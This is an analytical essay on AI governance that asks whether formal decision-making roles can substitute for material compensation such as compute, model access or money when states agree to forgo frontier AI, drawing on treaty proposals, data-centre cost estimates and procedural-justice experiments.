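# Seats and votes versus material benefits as compensation for states that forgo frontier AI

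## What states would give up and what they could be offered

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have most countries agree not to build the most capable systems. A state that stays out of an important technology may lose income, security and influence, so its government will ask for something in return. The compensation could be material: access to AI models, computing power, money, technology or security guarantees. It could also be voice, meaning a formal role in decisions about AI, from a right to give an opinion to a veto. The state offering compensation usually expects to give up less by granting voice, so both sides have reason to ask whether voice can replace some or all of the material benefits.

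Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Restraint is a state's verifiable decision not to develop frontier AI, or not to host its development. The leading states, currently the United States and China, are those whose companies or agencies develop frontier AI and which would offer the compensation. A recipient state is one that receives the request for restraint and the offer of compensation.

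### The bargain

In a hypothetical case, the United States asks a mid-sized country with good universities, cheap electricity and one ambitious AI company to ban training frontier models on its territory and to let inspectors check. The United States could offer that country's government discounted use of American models, a block of computing time, a yearly payment, or a seat on the body that decides how American companies test their models. Washington will not want to offer all of these, and it needs some idea of which ones the other government would accept in place of others.

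In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states in January 2025, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier capabilities. These states would have to give up existing programmes. If the United States or China asked others to forgo frontier AI, the other would be the hardest to persuade. Most other countries have no near prospect of training a frontier model themselves, but some could host a data centre for a company that does, so an agreement that left them out would achieve little. These countries would be giving up a future option more than an existing industry, and would probably ask for less in return.

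*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how the promise might read. Its first article would require each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and to avoid activities that materially advance toward it.

A leading state has several reasons to want others to forgo frontier AI. Cyberattacks and AI-aided biological weapons cross borders, so carelessness in one country can hurt others. Dennis and colleagues also report a concern among researchers that more developers at the frontier would mean more pressure on each to skip safety testing. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay by the forum author michel (2024) on what the US government could trade for cooperation, gives the less altruistic reason that a country with a secure lead has room to slow down and do more safety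 work. A recipient may well suspect that the request also protects the market share of American firms. Both that suspicion and the safety argument could be correct.

Restraint by all states may leave everyone safer, but each government gets most of that safety whether or not it joins, while a state that holds back bears the losses from doing so. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem and note that some governments may stay out of agreements for fear of harming their domestic AI industries. They also describe a fear of dependency, since a country that runs its economy and public services on foreign models is exposed if the provider threatens to cut it off. Compensation is meant to offset what a state loses individually for a benefit that all states share.

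Leading states can use threats as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced AI chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state that cannot buy the chips gives up less by promising not to use them, but such threats also make it harder to say what counts as compensation. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, and then present lifting those controls as a benefit. A sensible recipient would count only benefits that the market would not have provided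 anyway.

Governments that expect a generous offer in return for restraint may speed up their AI programmes to have something to give up, as michel points out.

### Kinds of voice

Voice comes in degrees. Most of the examples below come from outside AI, where the institutions are older and their rules more settled.

| Step | What the state can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn what the leading state is doing | Regular briefings on American AI development, a suggestion of michel |
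| Consultation | Give its opinion before others decide | Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which allies consult when one of them feels threatened |
| Seat | Sit in the meeting and speak, without a vote | The Holy See, an observer in the UN General Assembly |
| Vote | Count as one in a formal decision | Member states in the UN General Assembly |
| Weighted vote | Vote with a weight that depends on money or size | The International Monetary Fund, where votes rise with a country's financial quota |
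| Veto | Block a decision alone | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Control of a budget | Decide, alone or with others, where money goes | The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, whose executive committee has equal numbers of developing and developed countries |

The order is rough. A small country that moves from an equal vote to a weighted one usually loses influence. A veto only lets a state block decisions. Control of a budget comes last because it overlaps with material benefit, since a government that helps decide where a fund's money goes can try to send some of it home.

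The subject of the decision matters as much as the step. In AI, a state might have a say over which tests a model must pass, whether a company may release it, the rules for how it behaves, or who gets time on a shared computer. A government could value a bare right to propose safety tests more than a full vote in a body that only issues declarations. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a scale with milestones toward democratic decisions about AI, but the scale is meant to help organisations make legitimate decisions. A step that adds legitimacy may not make an offer more valuable to a foreign government as compensation.

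### Kinds of material benefit

Most of the examples and limits in the next table come from Dennis and colleagues. The security guarantee comes from michel.

| Benefit | Example | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Loans from the US Export-Import Bank for buying American AI, nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 | The provider can withdraw it, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet |
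| Computing power | A shared pool, much as European states jointly fund the physics laboratory CERN | It is of little use without engineers and data |
| Money | An international fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends | Voters in donor countries may object: in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income |
| Technology and training | An innovation lab in Nairobi, part of a $1 billion programme by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 | Trained people leave: reportedly only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022 |
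| Security guarantees | A place under the American nuclear umbrella | The recipient learns whether the guarantee holds only in a crisis |

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists much the same benefits for developing countries: controlled cross-border flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and development funds set up through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

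Cash is the most flexible item, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. Computing power and technical know-how are inputs to frontier AI, so a leading state that provides them as compensation may help the recipient develop the technology it is meant to forgo. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard and so draws the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

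Providers can partly guard against recipients using material benefits to gain frontier AI of their own. A cloud provider can check that nobody uses the donated computing time to train a high-risk model, and a company can let foreigners use a model over the internet without handing over its weights, the numerical parameters they would need to run it themselves. Both arrangements let the provider cut off access, so the recipient will value the benefit less. This makes seats and votes tempting for a leading state to offer, since they cannot be used to train a model.

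### What the benefit-sharing proposals treat voice as

A small literature on "AI benefit sharing" classifies these options, mostly with development aid and diplomacy in mind. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as any effort that helps AI's economic and social gains reach more countries, or reach them sooner. They divide it by stage of production. A leading state can share the resources used to build AI (computing power, data, talent, information about training), access to the finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

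Calls to share the benefits of AI have three motives. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. The third is geopolitical and includes encouraging restraint. A leading state could make benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement, which would reduce what other states think they lose by "losing" the race.

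A recipient's motives also affect what it will accept. A government that mainly wants growth can accept money, but one that wants self-determination may find that money doesn't provide it and that renting access to a foreign model leaves it with even less. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) press this objection in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They argue that benefit sharing is on course to reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China, and call for mechanisms to distribute "benefits, decision-making power or independence". Seats and votes would give a government with that worry a say in decisions, which money would not.

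The proposals relate voice to goods in different ways. Near the end of their paper, Dennis and colleagues call "sharing governance" an additional form of benefit sharing, one that would ensure that agreements reflect the interests of people in developing countries. They do not suggest that a state with more say should receive less computing power or money. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to increase both voice and goods for what it calls the Global AI Majority, countries mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. The later *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* from Oxford (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. This comes close to a bargain of goods for restraint, but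 voice is not one of the pillars.

Pairing participation with benefits is older than AI. *Fair and Equitable Benefit Sharing* (Morgera, 2017) recounts that the 1986 UN Declaration on the Right to Development linked "meaningful participation" to a fair distribution of benefits, though the declaration concerned what states owe their own populations. For AI, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) would link governance to equitable access, technical capability and meaningful participation.

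michel comes nearer to putting voice and goods on one scale. The essay lists "seats at the table" as one of four clusters of benefits, beside money and resources, frontier AI and national security. It then separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver about where it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Briefings and invitations to working groups fall under benefit-sharing. A veto over the development or release of a frontier model is power-sharing, and so is handing over the model's weights. The line is fuzzy, as the essay admits, since a large enough irrevocable payment also changes who is powerful. But it cuts across the division between voice and goods in a useful way. The lower steps of the ladder are cheap for the leading state because they leave its power alone, and michel suspects that a state asked to sacrifice something as significant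 as its own advanced AI programme may want more than ordinary benefits. If that is right, the voice that could pay for such a sacrifice is the voice that a leading state least wants to give.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) comes closest to describing an actual exchange. It proposes a joint international AI project alongside a global moratorium. Member states would influence the direction of AI development and share in the economic gains. The paper predicts that these benefits together would give states strong reasons to join even without access to the project's internal research, but it provides no evidence that any government would agree. It does not propose influence alone as a substitute for access.

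Draft treaty language can also be vague about material benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit the computing power that goes into AI. Its article on benefits commits each party to collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute them globally, but doesn't specify a sum.

### When a state would accept

The cost of restraint (C) is what a recipient state expects to lose by forgoing frontier AI, and so the least it would accept in return. The state accepts an offer when it values the material benefits and the promised voice together at C or more. Only the recipient's valuation matters in this test, so a seat may be worth very little even if the leading state had to go through a painful fight at home to grant it. The recipient will discount a promised vote by how likely it thinks the vote is to turn out empty, though promises of money and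 access can fail too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government estimates that restraint costs it $10 billion a year. Without a vote, it would want $10 billion a year in goods. If it would accept $8 billion in goods and a vote, the vote has replaced $2 billion of goods, and the two are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes up for less of the other. Substitution may have a limit, however. The same government might refuse to accept less than $6 billion in goods however many votes it received, because votes can't provide material benefits such as power stations.

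Voting rights and material benefits are complements when each makes the other more valuable. For example, a vote on the rules of a shared computing pool is worth more to a country that uses the pool, and that country's access is worth more if it can vote against its own expulsion. The government then has to value the package as a whole, because the value of the vote can't be worked out separately and deducted from the material compensation.

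The government might also accept the vote gladly and still ask for the full $10 billion, perhaps because it thinks it was owed a vote all along. That would not be strange, since over 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In that case, the vote may make the agreement fairer, but it saves the leading state no money.

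A recipient may also have a rival offer. The leading state would then have to beat that offer as well as compensate the recipient for its restraint. *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) describes an American approach that makes access conditional on political alignment, a Chinese one that appeals to the Global South by emphasizing inclusion, and a UN model accountable to all states. Some recipients also have leverage of their own. Wiaterek and Snoeij pointed out in April 2025, for example, that India was OpenAI's second-largest market.

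## What forgoing frontier AI costs a state, and what material benefits would cover

The cost of restraint (C) depends on what a state would have done without the agreement. A state that was never going to train a frontier model gives up much less than one that was about to, however valuable frontier AI turns out to be for others. An estimate of C therefore needs both the probability that the state would have succeeded in building a frontier model and the benefits it expected from one.

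### A way to estimate the loss

A state that forgoes frontier AI gives up some income, security and independence. The lost income is the profits from selling models, plus any growth that comes from having them sooner or more cheaply than foreign customers do. Gains that any customer gets don't count, because the state can still use other countries' models. The lost security is the military and intelligence advantages of a home-built model. The value of independence is what the government would pay to be free of a foreign supplier that can raise prices or cut off service.

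A state that holds back saves the cost of the programme. On the other hand it loses the option to build later, and it may have to turn away data centres and pay inspectors. Roughly:

C = chance of success × (income + security + independence) − cost of the programme + option to build later + lost hosting income and enforcement costs

If the programme would cost more than its expected gains, that part of the sum counts as zero, because the government wouldn't have started the programme.

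The option to build frontier AI later can be worth a lot even to states that would gain nothing by starting today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries could spend $20 billion on a joint model with a one-in-three chance of reaching the frontier, and that success would bring them $60 billion. The expected gain equals the cost, so they lose nothing by waiting. But if a $2 billion pilot would show whether the full project would work, they could run the pilot first and spend the $20 billion only if the result was good. A one-in-three chance of a $40 billion net gain is worth about $13.3 billion, or $11.3 billion after paying for the pilot. A permanent ban would remove all of that value, and a ban that expires in five years would remove less.

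The estimate of what a state loses by forgoing frontier AI should leave out anything the leading state offers in return. Otherwise, cheap model access would count twice, first by reducing the estimated loss and then as compensation for it.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a middle power without its own frontier models faces either dependency or weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data or withhold the best capabilities. If it avoids them, it may fall behind in productivity, science and military power. The paper therefore urges "AI bridge powers", countries with AI talent, data and computing power but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone, to build frontier models together.

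A state that forgoes frontier AI becomes dependent on foreign models if it gets access to them, and weak if it doesn't. Providing access can therefore replace weakness with dependence, which is probably a smaller problem but still a problem. Abecassis and colleagues don't estimate the monetary cost of either, and as advocates for a joint project they have a reason to present both as severe.

### The price of entry

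Most countries have a small chance of success because so few own the hardware. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from data on large chip clusters that the research group Epoch AI had gathered by May 2025. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is uncertain because smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will still own only about 5% in 2031.

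The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 had cost about $35.8 billion by August 2026, when it had 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The second largest, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, has 1,037 MW and has cost about $39.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI states in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

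The price of frontier AI computing is still rising. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if earlier trends hold, the leading system in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9,000 MW.

Abecassis and colleagues projected lower costs. They expected a leading computing cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and a leading training run to cost $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion in those years. Amazon's Indiana site has already cost nearly twice their 2028 cluster figure. The comparison is a little unfair, since they priced the hardware of one cluster, while a whole site can serve many users and several training runs. But a government that used their figures to judge whether it could afford to compete would probably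 be too optimistic.

Using AI from slightly behind the frontier is far cheaper. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It is longer in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor service from the companies that host open models may exaggerate it in private tests.

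A country that would never have built its own model can use free ones, which lag the best by four to eight months. That lag is a fair first measure of what the country loses in ordinary commercial use, but only while somebody keeps publishing weights. Many of the strongest open models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies. If China joined an agreement and its companies stopped releasing newer models while American companies kept developing theirs, the free models would fall further behind. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to such releases in any case.

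### States that could build alone

China has working frontier programmes, and its companies were expected to spend nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. It therefore has a high chance of producing competitive models, even with much less hardware. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

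Income may be the smaller part of China's loss. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. China's existing chips could still run the models it already has, so the money spent on them would not all be lost.

The loss of security is harder to value because it depends on what the United States does. If American companies carried on while Chinese ones stopped, the gap in cyber and military capabilities could keep growing, and it is difficult to name a payment that would make up for that. If both stopped and each could check the other, much of this loss would disappear. Verified American restraint is therefore probably worth more to Beijing than any money or chips Washington could offer. The same reasoning applies to an offer from Beijing to Washington, except that the United States would give up a larger business. Epoch puts investment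 in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

### States that need partners or make the chips

France, Germany, Japan and Canada would have a better chance of building frontier AI together than alone. Training is a large cost that doesn't grow with the number of users, so countries can share it and each pay for their own use. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They also cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier while spending less. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "Gigafactories" with over 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027.

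But the EU's €20 billion is well below the cost of Amazon's Indiana site, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Based on spending alone, the odds of keeping up look poor. They could improve if a new method made scale less important, and most of the value of the option to build later comes from that possibility for these countries.

The blueprint also counts gains that would remain even if Europe failed to reach the frontier, such as returning researchers, better datasets and computers for public services. A ban on frontier training would not affect most of these, so a European government that included the whole value of its AI strategy in C would overstate C.

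A coalition also makes it hard to determine how much each member loses by forgoing frontier AI. If a joint project needs both France and Germany, each can claim that its withdrawal would end the project and ask for the project's full value. A leading state that accepted both claims would pay twice. It could instead pay one of them early to withdraw, leaving the other with little to bargain with. Middle powers would do better to negotiate as a group and agree beforehand how to divide any payment.

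States that control part of the chip supply chain are in a different position. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan would lose little by promising not to train a frontier model of its own, but TSMC might lose many orders if all countries stopped building larger systems. Taiwan can also ask for compensation beyond its losses, because an agreement would be much easier to enforce with its help.

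### States that could not build at all

A country without the money, engineers or electricity for a frontier programme has almost no chance of succeeding at one, so it loses almost no income or security by forgoing it. It would have depended on foreign suppliers anyway. It does give up a small option value, since training could become much cheaper, but most of C for such a state comes from hosting and enforcement.

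Hosting data centres can be a substantial business, and Epoch's list includes two large ones in Johor, Malaysia. But much of the cost of such a site goes to foreign chip makers. A host that gave up frontier training could still rent its buildings to companies that run finished models, so it would lose only the extra income from training.

A rich country with no large data centre could also, in principle, rent computing time abroad for a leading training run, at the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected such a run would cost in 2026. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that chips in one country can serve users in another, and described companies using foreign facilities remotely. An agreement that covered only domestic hardware would miss both the government renting the computing time and the foreign supplier.

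A state could also ignore the smuggling of restricted chips through its territory. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Epoch found a much larger gap in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

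Most of the profit from such trade goes to middlemen, so a government that stops it gives up little revenue, though it has to pay for customs checks and may annoy a trading partner. The leading state may gain far more from good enforcement than the enforcing state loses, so it could pay well above C. But governments that police chips badly would then get more than those that already police them well.

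### What recent deals have provided

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists an estimated cost of $4.5 billion for a Meta site with about 53,000 chips of the same generation. At that rate, 35,000 chips, with the buildings and equipment to run them, would cost roughly $3 billion.

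The buyers pay that bill themselves. Washington contributed only permission, so as compensation the deal would be worth only as much as these chips improve on the best alternative on sale. Soliman links the approvals to security standards and sees those standards as a way to steer emerging markets toward American rather than Chinese technology. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a Georgetown University study of four deals with the two Gulf states, found that the deals vary considerably in how much operational control the United States keeps and how much sovereignty the host has.

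The American AI Exports Program is broader. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and the Commerce Secretary decides which serve the national interest. Hardware meets the American-content test if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States, and companies from China can't take part, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Approved groups may get faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit and diplomatic help, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The department had chosen the first 33 packages by mid-November 2026 and planned to take applications for specific deals from 30 November, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese wire report.

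This support goes to American sellers, and foreign buyers benefit only if it lowers prices or speeds up delivery. *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that federal rules make the help conditional, so even the sellers can't count on it. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the government to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

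The State Department's Pax Silica initiative deals with supply chains among partner countries. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department launched a programme in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. Faster trade could be valuable to a chip-making ally, but its value is hard to estimate without knowing how long the delays were before the programme.

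Washington could withdraw much of this. It can refuse or revoke a licence before chips ship, end a priority scheme or decline a loan, but recovering chips already in a foreign data centre would be much harder. None of the terms described here requires restraint, and the Gulf approvals, if anything, add to the buyers' ability to train large models. The deals show what leading states can supply and how they attach conditions, but not what compensation a government would accept for giving up frontier AI.

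### What the goods would cover

A leading state could offer more than these deals do. Computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost between $3 billion and $5 billion to build, before electricity and staff, based on the cost per unit of computing power at Colossus 2 and Amazon's Indiana site. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. If that continues, the same pool would equal about 2% of the largest site a year later. A promise of computing power should therefore specify a share of current capacity or a schedule of upgrades, because a fixed number of chips soon loses its value.

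| Loss | Goods that help | What they leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Money, shares in AI companies, cheap model access | Skills and businesses that would have grown up around a national developer |
| Security | Models for defensive use, a security guarantee | The supplier decides what the recipient's forces may use |
| Independence | Chips on home soil, downloaded weights | New chips and better models still come from abroad |
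| Option to build later | An expiry date, funds to keep researchers employed | The growing cost of catching up |

Income is the easiest loss to cover. States can already buy access to many models, so an offer of access compensates them only if it adds a discount, a guarantee of service, or early use of systems that companies would otherwise restrict. If access brings a state most of the gains from using AI, money can replace the profits a national developer might have earned.

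A subscription to frontier AI would not meet all of a state's security needs. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models bars most military uses, and they advise against running defence planning or critical infrastructure on systems that a state could lose the legal right to use. A leading state could write a special licence for an ally's armed forces, but, as with a security guarantee, the ally would learn only in a crisis whether it would be honoured.

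No payment fully covers the loss of independence. Money comes closest, because the recipient can spend it on several suppliers or on local services. But it can't buy frontier models from outside the United States and China if the agreement has stopped anyone else from developing them.

The goods that best preserve the option to build later, such as advanced chips, also make cheating easier. Putting an expiry date on the state's commitment avoids that problem, but the state would restart from further behind. If power at the largest AI site kept doubling every ten months, it would be 64 times today's level after a five-year wait.

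## Whether being heard makes people accept a loss

Money and computing power do not make up for all of a recipient's loss, chiefly its loss of independence. The idea that a say in decisions could make up for this cheaply rests on about fifty years of research into how individuals react to the decisions of judges, managers and local councils. The main finding, known as the fair-process effect, is that people accept an unfavourable outcome more readily when they think the procedure was fair. MacCoun (2005) reviewed this research in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* and found that people cared about fair procedure in surveys and experiments on lawsuits, policing and tax compliance, in North America, Europe and Asia.

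### Why people value being heard

Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975) started the field. It distinguished decision control, which is the power to decide or refuse the result of a dispute, from process control, which is the power to choose which facts and arguments the judge hears. Someone who goes to court gives up decision control but may keep a good deal of process control. Thibaut and Walker thought that people value process control because they expect it to bring them a better result, which is an instrumental view of voice.

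Lind and Tyler offered a rival account in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). In their view, a person learns from being heard or ignored whether the group and its leaders regard them as a full member. Tyler and Meares (2014) apply the idea to legal authorities, arguing that people take their treatment as information about how the authority sees them and their groups. On this account, people also value being heard even if it changes nothing.

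Which account is right affects how much a leading state would have to concede. Consultation, which takes little more than time, may be enough if people mainly want respect, but if they mainly want results, the state would have to give them real influence.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tried to separate the two motives. They had 179 undergraduates work on a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only after it was fixed, and the rest not at all. Students rated the procedure fairest when they spoke beforehand, less fair when they spoke afterwards, and least fair when they couldn't speak.

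Students who gave their opinion after the goal was set gave higher fairness ratings than students who never gave one. Their opinion could no longer change the goal, so this suggests that being heard has some value apart from any influence on the outcome. Students who spoke before the goal was set gave still higher ratings, which suggests that people also care about influence. But these ratings measured fairness, and a student can consider a procedure fair and still resent the goal.

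In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) point out another weakness in the design. According to later research, people who speak after a decision often believe they may still affect what they get. Hildreth and his co-authors therefore asked people directly what they expected. They gave 129 undergraduates five minutes to list unusual uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas were better than other people's. The experimenter told the others that participants normally got this chance, but that they would write about their home towns instead.

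Students who had made their case were more confident of winning and rated the procedure as fairer (6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale). But the students most confident of winning were not the ones who found the procedure fairest, so hope of winning the prize did not explain the fairness ratings.

A second experiment with 355 people added a group who wrote about their home towns and were not told that anyone could make a case. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among people with voice, 6.28 in this uninformed group and 6.09 among people who knew they had missed out. Feeling respected explained the difference between people with voice and those who knew they had missed out, but not the smaller difference between people with voice and the uninformed group. Part of the apparent benefit of voice may come from avoiding a visible snub, in which case a seat would matter more to a country whose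 neighbours already have one.

### How voice can backfire

Folger (1977), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice*, studied both whether people had a voice and whether an unfair outcome improved over time. His work drew attention to how people who speak up and then see no improvement can become frustrated and end up more resentful than if nobody had asked them.

The creativity contest suggests one reason for this. Only half of the students could win, but giving them all a chance to make a case raised their confidence that they would. If ten countries each gained the right to argue for a larger share of a computing pool, each would probably expect to get one, and most would be disappointed.

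People also seem to give little credit for a fair procedure when they suspect that the authority is using it for show. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) describes two earlier studies of this problem. Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick (1985) found that having a voice brought no benefit when people did not trust the authority to consider their views. In De Cremer's 2004 experiment, an authority evaluated people's performance on tests, and accurate evaluation made the procedure seem fairer only to people who expected the authority to be unbiased.

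### When the decision-maker belongs to another group

People often expect members of other groups to favour their own side, so they are less likely to believe a decision-maker from another group. Ståhl and colleagues tested whether a reputation for impartiality would help. They asked 128 students at a Swedish university to imagine working in the Blue department of a company, where a manager from the Red department would give an attractive post either to them or to a Red colleague. Some students read that this manager often favoured Red employees, and others read that the manager never did. The students then read whether they could argue their case and whether they got the post.

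In the second experiment, another 128 students did a counting task on a computer. A supervisor would give a bonus prize either to them or to another worker, who supposedly shared the supervisor's style of thinking. Some students saw survey results in which people with their own style of thinking had called the supervisor biased. The supervisor then either asked students for their opinion about the prize or told them that their opinion was of no interest.

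| Decision-maker's reputation | Voice | Willingness to accept (first experiment) | Intention to protest (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | No | 5.94 | 4.36 |
| Impartial | Yes | 6.61 | 2.95 |
| Favours own group | No | 6.44 | 3.83 |
| Favours own group | Yes | 6.00 | 3.63 |

When the decision-maker was impartial, arguing their case raised students' acceptance by 0.67 points and reduced their intention to protest by 1.41 points, both on scales from 1 to 7. When the decision-maker was biased, neither difference was statistically significant, and acceptance was slightly lower among students who had argued their case. The averages include winners and losers.

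These results are the best evidence here for offering voice. Getting the post raised acceptance by only 0.44 points on average, less than voice did under an impartial manager. But nearly everyone in the first experiment was willing to accept the decision, which limited how large either effect could be. The experimenters also told the students what the manager's reputation was. Earning such a reputation is harder, particularly for a government that also speaks for its own AI companies.

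### How much procedure matters beside the outcome

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argued that the effects of procedure and outcome depend on each other, so neither can be judged alone. The usual form of the argument is that fair treatment matters most to people who get a bad result. That would suit a leading state, which would be offering a voice to states that were giving something up.

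Later experiments give this idea little support. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, found no sign that the effect of procedure depends on the outcome, and neither did Hildreth and colleagues in their larger experiment. Interactions like this are hard to detect in small samples, so the idea may still be right.

Esaiasson and colleagues ran 27 experiments in Sweden and then one more with a national sample. In 18 of the 27, participants read about an imagined decision, usually whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. The researchers varied who made the decision (voters in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials) or how it was made. The other nine took place in high schools and used real money. Each class received about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration. The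 researchers recorded each student's preference and used a randomly assigned procedure to reach a decision. They then asked students how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

They describe the effect of getting the preferred outcome as about twice that of the procedure, but their coefficients show a wider gap in most cases. Across the 27 comparisons, the unweighted average effect on acceptance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. On the seven-point scale participants filled in, that is about two points for the outcome and a quarter of a point for the procedure. The outcome had a statistically significant overall effect on acceptance in all 27 comparisons, and the procedure in only seven.

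| Comparison | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts, on religious symbols (adults) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Discussion before experts decide about the class money | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Discussion before the class votes on the money | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Neutral instead of biased organiser of a class vote | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Referendum instead of elected politicians, on a local begging ban (national sample of 1,001) | 0.02 | 0.42 |

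The discussion before an expert decision comes closest to a seat without a vote. It raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.17 but hardly changed acceptance. Only 118 students took part, so the true effect on acceptance could be as high as 0.10, which would still be smaller than the effect of the outcome. Among students who were going to vote, discussing the matter first did not make the procedure seem fairer.

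In the schools, procedure had its largest effect when the organisers overrode a vote, which lowered acceptance more than discussion raised it. They made some classes vote a second time, in favour of the side that had just lost, and acceptance was lower there than in classes whose first vote stood.

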